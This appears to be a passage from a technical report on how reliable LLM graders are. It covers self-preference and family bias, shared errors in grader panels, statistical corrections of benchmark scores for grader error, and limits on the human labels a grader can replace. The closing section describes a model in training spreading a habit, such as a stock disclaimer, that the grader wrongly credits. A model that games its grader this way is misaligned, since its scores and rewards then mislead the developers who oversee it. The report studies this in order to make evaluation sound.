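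A team could estimate how much a feature affects scores on a benchmark by removing it from the models' actual answers and running the grader again. For example, it could convert all markdown to plain text. The change in the score would then estimate the effect of formatting, as long as the conversion didn't make the answers harder to understand. Counting apologies in real answers isn't enough to measure their effect on the score, because many of them come with a genuine refusal, and those answers really are safer.

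## Experiments on graders that mark their own model family

A grader's mark also shouldn't depend on who wrote the answer. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B gets a mathematics question wrong and then, as a grader, marks its own answer correct. It may favor its own text, which is self-preference in the narrow sense. It may favor text from any Qwen model, because models in one family share training data and habits of style. Or it may repeat the mistake while checking, in which case it would mark that answer correct whoever wrote it.

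A team can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the grader, and can keep the grader from favoring related models by choosing one from another family. Neither change reliably prevents the grader from sharing the graded model's mistakes, because models from different companies often get the same questions wrong.

### Training a model to recognize its own summaries

Much of the later work builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. It had to choose the better summary in one test and identify its own in another.

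For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1. If GPT-4's summaries were better than GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, two accurate graders would give GPT-4 a score of 0.6 and GPT-3.5 a score of 0.4, for a total of 1. A higher total means that at least one grader is inaccurate, and this check requires no human labels. But it doesn't show that either model favors its summaries because it wrote them, since each may write in the style it rates highest.

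To test whether models prefer their own text partly because they recognize it, Panickssery and colleagues used fine-tuning to change how well the models recognized it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

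The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, though they acknowledged that a correlation could not prove it. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or vowel count of two summaries, and these models' scores fell on the same line. This suggests that the recognition training had no special side effect. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more confident in all its choices between two texts, which pushes both scores away from the middle.

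In another test, the prompt named the author of each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled with its own name. The false labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. Graders can evidently respond to a name, which is a good reason to hide authors' names, but this doesn't show that they recognize their own unlabeled text and favor it for that reason.

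### When a model's own answer is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. This possibility is hard to test with news summaries, which have no answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and coding questions. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers checked which answers were right.

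The graders that answered more questions correctly also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On the mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

These two figures are compatible. Suppose a grader's own answer is right in 96 of 100 such cases. If it chooses itself in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, about 96.5% of its choices of itself are correct. Its verdicts are right in 96.6 cases on average, compared with 96 for a grader that always chose its own answer without reading either.

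The 86% still doesn't prove self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right and may repeat its original mistake when it checks. To separate these causes, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer unchanged. If the grader votes for the substitute as often as for its own answer, authorship doesn't explain its vote.

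The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Six of their results show how much the control matters. For the news summaries, which can't be wrong in the same sense, the table covers cases where GPT-5 judged the grader's own summary worse than the competing one. The third and fourth columns give the average probability that the grader voted for the worse answer.

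| Grader | Task | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
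| GPT-3.5 Turbo | XSUM | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 | 173 |

About half of the self-preference results lost statistical significance, and Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference goes beyond the control. But graders varied widely, and in this average those that favored other models' worse answers partly cancel out those that favored their own. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, two of the strongest models tested, still had an excess of about 20 points on some tasks. Because people are more likely to choose strong models as graders, the average probably understates self-preference in practice.

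GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the graders from the original summary experiment, disfavored their own summaries on this measure. That result is less certain than the ones on mathematics, because GPT-5, which has the same developer as both graders, supplied the labels, and because a substitute summary that also lost to the competitor's might still have been better than the grader's own. For questions with known answers, the researchers also ran a test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were similar but less precise, so much of what earlier studies called self-preference seems to come from graders repeating their own mistakes.

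The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, having graders reason at length before they grade. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that graders favored their own wrong answers less when they did this. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases but tended to increase the excess for Qwen models.

### Twenty graders and answers of equal quality

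Open-ended questions have no wrong answers to substitute, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matched answers by quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from the other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

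LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of these pairs. When it compared two answers by other models, it chose a given answer in both orders 43.4% of the time. The difference, 0.307, is its self-preference score, the highest in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, because it chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. In all, eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

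A Tech Times news report on the study, *When AI Grades AI* (2026), said that advanced capability does not reduce self-preference and can worsen it. The first claim is fair, but the second is doubtful because the study found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Of the 13 graders that were best at spotting a much better answer, six favored themselves, four favored others and three were roughly neutral.

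There are also reasons to treat the individual scores with caution. The two models that judged quality differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Three human experts agreed with 79.8% of the equal-or-unequal labels, which is respectable for pairs chosen to be close but leaves many of them in doubt. The scores by task are also inconsistent with the overall scores. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an overall score of 0.124 but scores between 0.336 and 0.540 on the three kinds of task that make up 86% of the questions, and no possible score on the rest could bring the total that low.

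Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot remove a grader's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although they say it does. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the grader consistently prefers one answer, exactly one of the two entries counts, whichever answer that is. The baseline therefore depends only on how consistent the grader is. A grader that writes and prefers long answers would get a positive score even if it favored equally long answers by other models just as much.

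To reduce self-preference, the researchers had graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though more than half of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference score fell by 69.9%.

### Marks from the model and from its peers

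A simpler way to look for self-preference is to compare the mark a model gives its own answer with the marks other models give that answer. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and marked every answer from 1 to 10. Most models gave their own answers higher marks than the other 11 did, but several gave about the same or lower marks.

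On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, the average mark a model received from its peers had a correlation of 0.904 with its accuracy, compared with 0.538 for the mark it gave itself. This supports leaving a model's own marks out of a ranking. It is weaker evidence of self-preference, because each model's mark for itself comes from one grader, which may be lenient or strict with everyone, while the peer mark averages marks from 11 graders. The lower correlation is also uncertain because there were only 12 models, and its 95% interval is roughly −0.05 to 0.85.

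Leaving out the marks models give themselves doesn't make the ranking impartial. Margalit and colleagues note that a model can still improve its rank by marking its competitors down.

### Related models and preference leakage

A grader may favor its own text without recognizing it. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), graders tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own likely output. If that is the cause, graders should also favor models with similar training. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other models to set the correct verdicts, supports this idea. It found that both the style of the answers and the data used in a grader's later training influenced its self-preference.

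A grader can also favor models trained on its own answers. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. Suppose model A writes the training answers for model B, and a benchmark then uses A to compare B with an unrelated model. B has learned some of A's phrasing and structure, so A may favor B's answers even though it didn't write them. Researchers call this preference leakage. Tech Times describes three versions of it, in which the training data comes from the grader itself, a direct ancestor or descendant of the grader, or another model in the grader's family.

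Preference leakage is hard to detect from outside because most laboratories don't disclose where their training data came from. Researchers could test for it by training two copies of the same model, one on answers by model A and one on answers by model B, and having both A and B compare the copies. If each grader favored the copy trained on its own answers, a difference in quality couldn't explain both verdicts. The Tech Times article explains the mechanism but doesn't measure it, so it isn't evidence that leakage has changed the results of any particular benchmark.

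*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests grading with a model family that none of the systems under test use. A laboratory that rates its own work with its own models can't follow this advice. Even when a team can follow it, some bias may remain because different companies train their models on overlapping data.

It is uncertain how much of the measured self-preference is family preference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two. The substitution test has a similar limit, because if some of the substitutes came from models in the grader's family, subtracting those votes would hide family preference.

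### Making the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are and whether graders favor the models most like them. The researchers calculated similarity with the formula for Cohen's kappa, but defined the agreement expected by chance differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For accuracies a and b and n options per question, it is

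ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1).

Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually choose the same option 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not only their final choices.)

Nine graders then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Across all the models, graders gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35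 and 0.65, depending on the grader.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who favor candidates like themselves, but it can arise without favoritism. Suppose a grader works out its own answer to each question and marks a response correct only when the two match. Its score for a model is then the rate at which they agree, so a model that shares its mistakes scores higher than an equally accurate model that makes different ones. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the response in another style would not change these scores. A reliable reference answer should help much more, because the grader no longer has to depend on its own solution.

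Graders from different companies can share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of grader on 5,003 rubric judgments that people had also made. Three were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before giving a verdict. The others were decision models, which only output a probability for each permitted answer. When the decision model Jev was wrong with high confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

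Bias toward their own model family can't explain much of the graders' overlap in errors, since the material included student essays and chemistry answers written by people. But some of the "errors" may come from the labels. On most of the rating tasks, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the people followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. If so, the shared errors would reflect a difference in standards rather than a failure to understand the answers. The figures also cover only the decision models' most confident errors, so overlap across all errors may be lower.

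Stronger models from the same three companies repeated those errors too. This fits a wider trend: Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

### The arithmetic of a panel

Some teams use a panel of graders and take the majority verdict. Suppose three graders each mark 10% of answers wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

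3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three graders are each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, a panel that decides by majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If the three are wrong on the same answers, the panel is also wrong on 10%, and the second and third graders add cost without improving accuracy.

Real panels are likely to fall between these cases. Suppose all the graders misjudge the same 5% of answers and make their other errors independently.

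| Overlap between errors | Three graders | Five graders |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half of each grader's errors shared by all | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Complete | 10% | 10% |

With half of the errors shared, adding two more graders barely helps, because no number of graders can bring the error rate below 5%. All three graders agree on the wrong verdict for about 5% of answers, so a team that sends only split votes to a human marker will miss these errors.

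Partly overlapping errors can be worse than completely overlapping ones. If three graders are each wrong on 10% of answers, the majority is wrong on 10% when their errors overlap completely, but on 15% when exactly two graders share each error. A panel can also be wrong more often than its best member. If one grader is wrong 5% of the time, the other two are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.6% of answers.

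Mixing model families helps most when the graders have different faults, such as the opposite position biases in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's jury. Graders from different families should also differ in which family they favor, but voting may not cancel out these preferences. Suppose two answers are equally good, and one comes from the same family as one of three graders. If that grader always chooses the related answer and the other two choose at random, the related answer wins whenever at least one of them votes for it, which is 75% of the time. Replacing the related grader with an unrelated one would reduce this to 50%.

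A mixed panel helps little with questions that all the model families get wrong, or with wrong answers that mislead every grader, such as the 13 in the physics study. The same limit applies when researchers check a grader against several other models, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with a panel of three.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a related way of combining graders, in which a decision model marks first and passes its least certain cases to a language model. Even with the cutoff chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader. The second grader could improve the result only where it was right and the first was wrong, and there were few such cases. A team can estimate how common they are in its own panel by having people label a sample of answers and checking how often the other graders are right when the best one is wrong.

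## What grader error does to a reported score

A benchmark score is the share of answers the grader marked correct, which can differ from the share that are correct. The size of the difference depends on the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it marks correct (one minus the false rejection rate), and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong (one minus the false credit rate).

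### From error rates to a score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The grader marks 570 of the 600 correct answers as correct and also credits 80 of the 400 wrong ones. The model's score is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%, although it was right only 60% of the time. In general,

expected score = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

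With this grader, the formula simplifies to 0.20 + 0.75 × true accuracy. A model that gets everything wrong scores 20%, a perfect model scores 95%, and a 10-point gain in true accuracy raises the reported score by only 7.5 points. The factor 0.75 is Youden's J, defined as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose marks are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

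At a true accuracy of 80%, the grader rejects 40 correct answers and credits 40 wrong ones, so the errors cancel out. The score is correct at that level, but it is too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones. The same grader can therefore look lenient in one evaluation and strict in another.

The distortion can be much larger than in this example. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two small models on law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B answered 33.4% of the questions correctly, but the grader gave it a score of 72.3%. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 30.8% correctly and received 69.8%. The grader marked only about three in ten wrong answers as wrong, but the task was unusually hard because it had no answer key and was given only the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed.

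The measured gap between the two models was still almost exactly right, at 2.5 points compared with a true gap of 2.6, but only because the grader happened to overrate both by about the same amount, 39 points. On the same questions, Gemma 4 31B, a generally better grader, put Gemma 3 four points behind the other model.

### Correcting the score

A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

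corrected score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the corrected score is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In practice, a team has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a collection of answers marked by both people and the grader. Those estimates are uncertain too, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include that uncertainty in the confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments for limited samples, the variance of the corrected score is

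[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the reported score, n is the number of test answers, and θ is the corrected score. The grader's specificity, q₀, is estimated from m₀ wrong answers, and its sensitivity, q₁, is estimated from m₁ correct answers.

With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the three terms are 0.00023, 0.00026 and 0.00017. Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives a variance of 0.00116 and a 95% interval of 60% plus or minus about 7 points. The usual interval, which ignores grader error, is 65% plus or minus 3 points. It is narrower but excludes the true value of 60%, and grading more answers would only narrow it further around 65%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a somewhat worse grader, the usual interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the two kinds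 of error cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

Even with unlimited test answers, the corrected interval would shrink only to plus or minus 5.4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Doubling the calibration set instead would narrow the interval almost as much. The interval's width also depends on how the calibration labels are split between correct and incorrect answers. A rule proposed by Lee and colleagues would split 200 labels almost evenly here, but for a model with a reported score of 93.5% and the same grader, it would assign about 176 to correct answers.

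A team could also skip the grader and use its 200 human labels to measure the model directly. If the labeled answers are a random sample of the model's answers, this gives an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points, about the same as the corrected interval based on 1,000 graded answers. Lee and colleagues work out when correction is better, assuming grading is free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for correction to help at all. At 0.90, it helps only for models whose true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

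Seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, were checked against human votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for correction to beat using the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the grader.

Lee and colleagues corrected GPT-4.1-mini's marks for six Chatbot Arena models, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. The average error in the win rates fell close to zero, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

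The formula also extends to scales with more than two grades, using a table that gives the probability of each mark for each true grade. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated paper reviews with six possible recommendations and a grader that used the middle of the scale too often. The grader reported 312 "weak accept" papers when the true number was 250, and correction reduced this to 265. For "strong accept", the true number was 50, the raw count was 43 and the corrected estimate was 57, so correction brought no improvement there, although Lee and colleagues claim better recovery across all categories. A larger table takes more labels to estimate, especially for rare grades.

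### Subtracting the average error

If the human labels cover the model's own answers, they are direct evidence of its accuracy, but the Rogan-Gladen formula uses them only to estimate the grader's error rates. Prediction-powered inference uses them more fully. It averages the grader's marks on all the answers, then subtracts the average amount by which the grader overrated the labeled ones. In the running example, it subtracts 5 points from 65%, giving 60%.

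An improved version, PPI++, adjusts the size of the correction to how closely the grader's marks follow the human ones. If the marks are useless, the estimate uses only the human labels. With 200 randomly chosen human labels and 1,000 other graded answers, the interval in the example is plus or minus 4.8 points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone.

But the subtraction requires labels for answers from the model under test. Suppose a team reuses the 5-point subtraction for a second model that is right 90% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The second model's raw score is 87.5%, so subtracting 5 points gives 82.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 90%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many of the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, but the advantage disappears if the grader's error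 rates differ between models.

### When the ranking reverses

If the grader does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model's answers, its errors shrink the gaps between models' scores but don't change their ranking. The ranking can change if the grader misses one model's mistakes more often than another's.

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B 62%, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. A's wrong answers are fluent and plausible, so the grader's specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B. A then scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 65.0%, and B scores 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.05, or 60.8%, so the worse model appears to lead by 4.2 points.

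Pooling the two models' calibration data doesn't fix this. If each model contributes the same number of wrong answers, the pooled specificity is 0.875 and the corrected scores are 63.6% for A and 58.5% for B, so the false lead grows to 5.1 points. Shared calibration can never change the order, because both scores go through the same formula. It divides the gap between them by J, which widens a misleading gap.

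Calibrating the grader separately for each model gives the true scores, 60% and 62%, but with 100 correct and 100 wrong answers labeled per model, the interval around the 2-point difference is plus or minus 8 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points would take about 17 times as many test answers and labels.

Fiedler's experiments show the same failure with real models. In the shared version, the grader's error rates came only from Qwen's answers, as they might if a team reused its labels for an old model's answers to evaluate a new model. The separate version used PPI++ and the same total number of human labels, split between the models. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

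| Subject | True gap | Raw marks | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

When Mistral Large graded biology answers, it marked 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers wrong, but only 1% of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma 3's score with Qwen's error rates lowered it from 69.9% to 24.4%, although Gemma 3 had answered 76.6% of the questions correctly. The 95% interval for Gemma 3's corrected score minus Qwen's ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Gemma 3 was far worse, when it was actually the better model. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead by 10 points.

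In mathematics, the models were practically equal, but both the raw marks and the shared calibration gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. When the true gap is close to zero, even a small difference in error rates can produce a false winner.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before trusting a comparison and treating a clear difference in J as evidence against shared calibration. The biology comparison fails this test. The mathematics and engineering comparisons pass because their intervals for the difference in J include zero, though Fiedler acknowledges that passing isn't enough.

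One reason is that J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite differences can cancel. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on one model's answers, and 0.80 and 0.95 on another's, has a J of 0.75 for both. If both models are right 60% of the time, they will score 65% and 50%. Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen but its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. Comparing the two rates separately would have exposed the problem there and in mathematics, where sensitivity differed by 6 points and the interval excluded zero.

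Fiedler's advice on reporting is useful whichever correction a team chooses. A report should state whether and how the scores are corrected, whether the models share calibration data, and how large the calibration set is. It should also give sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and explain which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. If the diagnostics look bad, the team should weaken its claim rather than pick the method with the most favorable result.

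### Separating strictness from favoritism

Researchers at AISI have proposed a way to estimate, during the evaluation itself, both how strict a grader is in general and how much it favors particular models. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each mark on a scale from 1 to 10 as the result of an underlying level:

level = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the graded model + effect of this grader on this model.

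Cutpoints, also estimated from the data, divide the range of levels into the ten marks. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

Suppose people give model A an average score of 7 and model B an average of 6, while a grader gives them 6 and 4. The grader is 1.5 points stricter than people overall. If it were equally strict with both models, A's lead wouldn't change. But it is 1 point stricter with A and 2 points stricter with B, which doubles A's lead. The last term in the equation captures this.

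The method can also explain why markers disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that works for any number of markers, was below zero, which suggests that the markers agreed no more than they would by chance. When Dubois and colleagues removed each marker's general strictness from the model's predictions, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from people consistently giving higher marks than the grader.

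Dubois and colleagues simulated all their data, so their examples show how to use the method but not how large these effects are in real graders. The method also needs human marks, or some other independent standard, for answers from each model. Without that standard, the grader's marks can be the same whether it favors one model or that model is actually better.

### Near the ceiling

As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, it gives fewer wrong answers for the grader to catch and more correct answers that the grader can wrongly reject. The table shows this for the original grader, which has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80.

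| True accuracy | Reported score | Marked failures that are grader errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65.0% | 9% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 20% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 36% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 54% |
| 98% | 93.5% | 75% |

A model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly. The grader rejects 49 of the correct answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. About three quarters of the 65 rejected answers are correct, so a developer who reads them to find the model's weaknesses will mostly be reading the grader's mistakes.

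The correction formula is right on average here but very imprecise. With the same calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the interval is 98% plus or minus 6 points, too wide to distinguish this model from one that is right 93% of the time. Using the 200 labels to measure the model directly would give an interval of about plus or minus 2 points.

Having people check only the 65 marked failures would take even less work. They would restore the 49 correct answers and raise the score to 98.4%. The remaining error comes from the four wrong answers that the grader credited, which nobody would recheck. This works because the model gets so few answers wrong. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the same procedure would leave 80 wrong answers credited and inflate the score further, to 68%.

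### How many human labels a grader can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on what corrections of this kind can achieve. It considers the case where the grader's marks and the true labels each class an answer as either right or wrong. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and many more answers have only the grader's marks.

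Their first theorem is that no unbiased method that treats the questions as interchangeable can make one human label worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true labels. This limit holds no matter how many marks the grader provides. PPI++ with the best weighting is optimal in this setting.

The second theorem also assumes that the grader agrees with the true labels on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the model gets right. Under that assumption, ρ² is at most 0.5, so each human label used with the grader is worth at most two used without it. A team that would need 1,000 expert labels without a grader would still need at least 500 with one.

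Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the grader also makes 50 mistakes, so its agreement with the correct grades is 95%. At best, the grader rejects all 50 wrong answers along with 50 correct ones, and each human label is worth about 1.9 labels used without the grader. At worst, the grader marks every answer correct, and the human labels are worth no more than they would be without it.

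Applying the first theorem to the grader from the earlier examples shows how its value falls as the model improves:

| True accuracy of the model | Agreement with true labels | Most that one human label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89.0% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 93.5% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 94.3% | 1.5 |
| 98% | 94.7% | 1.2 |

Agreement rises down the table even as the grader becomes less useful. High agreement can also mislead a team that doesn't correct the scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. Unless a team using such a grader knows more about its errors, it can be sure of the order of two models only if their scores differ by more than 20 points. To be sure of the order of two models 2 points apart, it would need agreement above 99% on both.

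These results matter most for new models that are stronger than any available grader. Without an answer key, a grader may be wrong more often than the model it is grading. In the extreme case, the ranking reverses. Suppose a grader answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Two stronger models both get those 80 right. Of the other 20, the first model gets 5 right and the second gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But on those 20 questions the grader marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it reports scores of 95 for the first model and 85 for the second.

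Real models don't improve so neatly, and multiple-choice questions with more options weaken the effect. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, to mark the ten best models on the MMLU benchmark. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated how many ground-truth labels a grader could save on MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong marks, the grader saved more than half the labels only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In most other cases it saved well under half. Replacing those marks with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer helped somewhat, but still saved no more than half the labels when the graded model was of similar or greater strength.

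The graders in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to newer graders too. It depends on whether the grader is right more often than the model it grades, and improving the graders doesn't help on this measure if the models improve as quickly.

The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, as is probably true when the grader has a reference answer, like o3-mini in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A grader trained for a particular task may also beat the limit. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, one label used with the grader can be worth up to four used without it. If it makes a tenth as many, one label can be worth up to 20. Dorner and colleagues note that dividing the answers into groups and sampling from each could also help, though in their tests of new models it rarely saved more than half of the labels.

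### Error rates that belong to one set of answers

Every correction assumes that the grader's errors on the calibration answers are a good guide to its errors on the test answers. Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. They acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break this assumption, and Fiedler's biology results show that it can fail badly.

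A grader's specificity is an average over many kinds of wrong answers. Suppose a grader catches 95% of obvious mistakes and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of an older model's mistakes are obvious, the grader's specificity on its answers is 0.84. If a stronger model makes far fewer obvious mistakes, so that 80% of its mistakes are subtle, the specificity falls to 0.51.

If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95, the model's raw score is 90.4%. A team that corrects this score using the grader's specificity on the older model's answers, 0.84, gets 94.2%. The correction increases the error from 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

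Estimating error rates separately for different kinds of answer can reduce this problem. Lee and colleagues suggest separating short and long answers, for example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers. But the groups have to reflect the differences between answers that affect the grader's error rates. A team can sort answers by length automatically, but separating subtle mistakes from obvious ones requires someone who can recognize the subtle ones. The only direct way to check whether the error rates hold for a new model is to label some of its own answers.

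All of these methods also treat the human marks as correct, so the corrected score still counts wrong answers as right when both the human markers and the grader accept them. The confidence interval doesn't include this error, because it covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of answers.

A correction also changes only the average, not the individual marks. In the first example, it shows that about 80 of the 650 credited answers are wrong, but not which ones. That is enough for a benchmark score, but training rewards each answer according to its own mark, so a model can still gain from a false credit even if the developer knows exactly how often the grader makes that error.

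## Experiments that train a model against a grader

Training reinforces answers that the grader wrongly credits, so the grader's false credit rate can rise even if the grader stays the same. The rise can be sudden. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a habit that the grader wrongly credits, such as a stock disclaimer, and each training step raises the habit's odds by 2%. The share of answers containing the habit would be 28% after 100 steps, 73% after 200 and 95% after 300.

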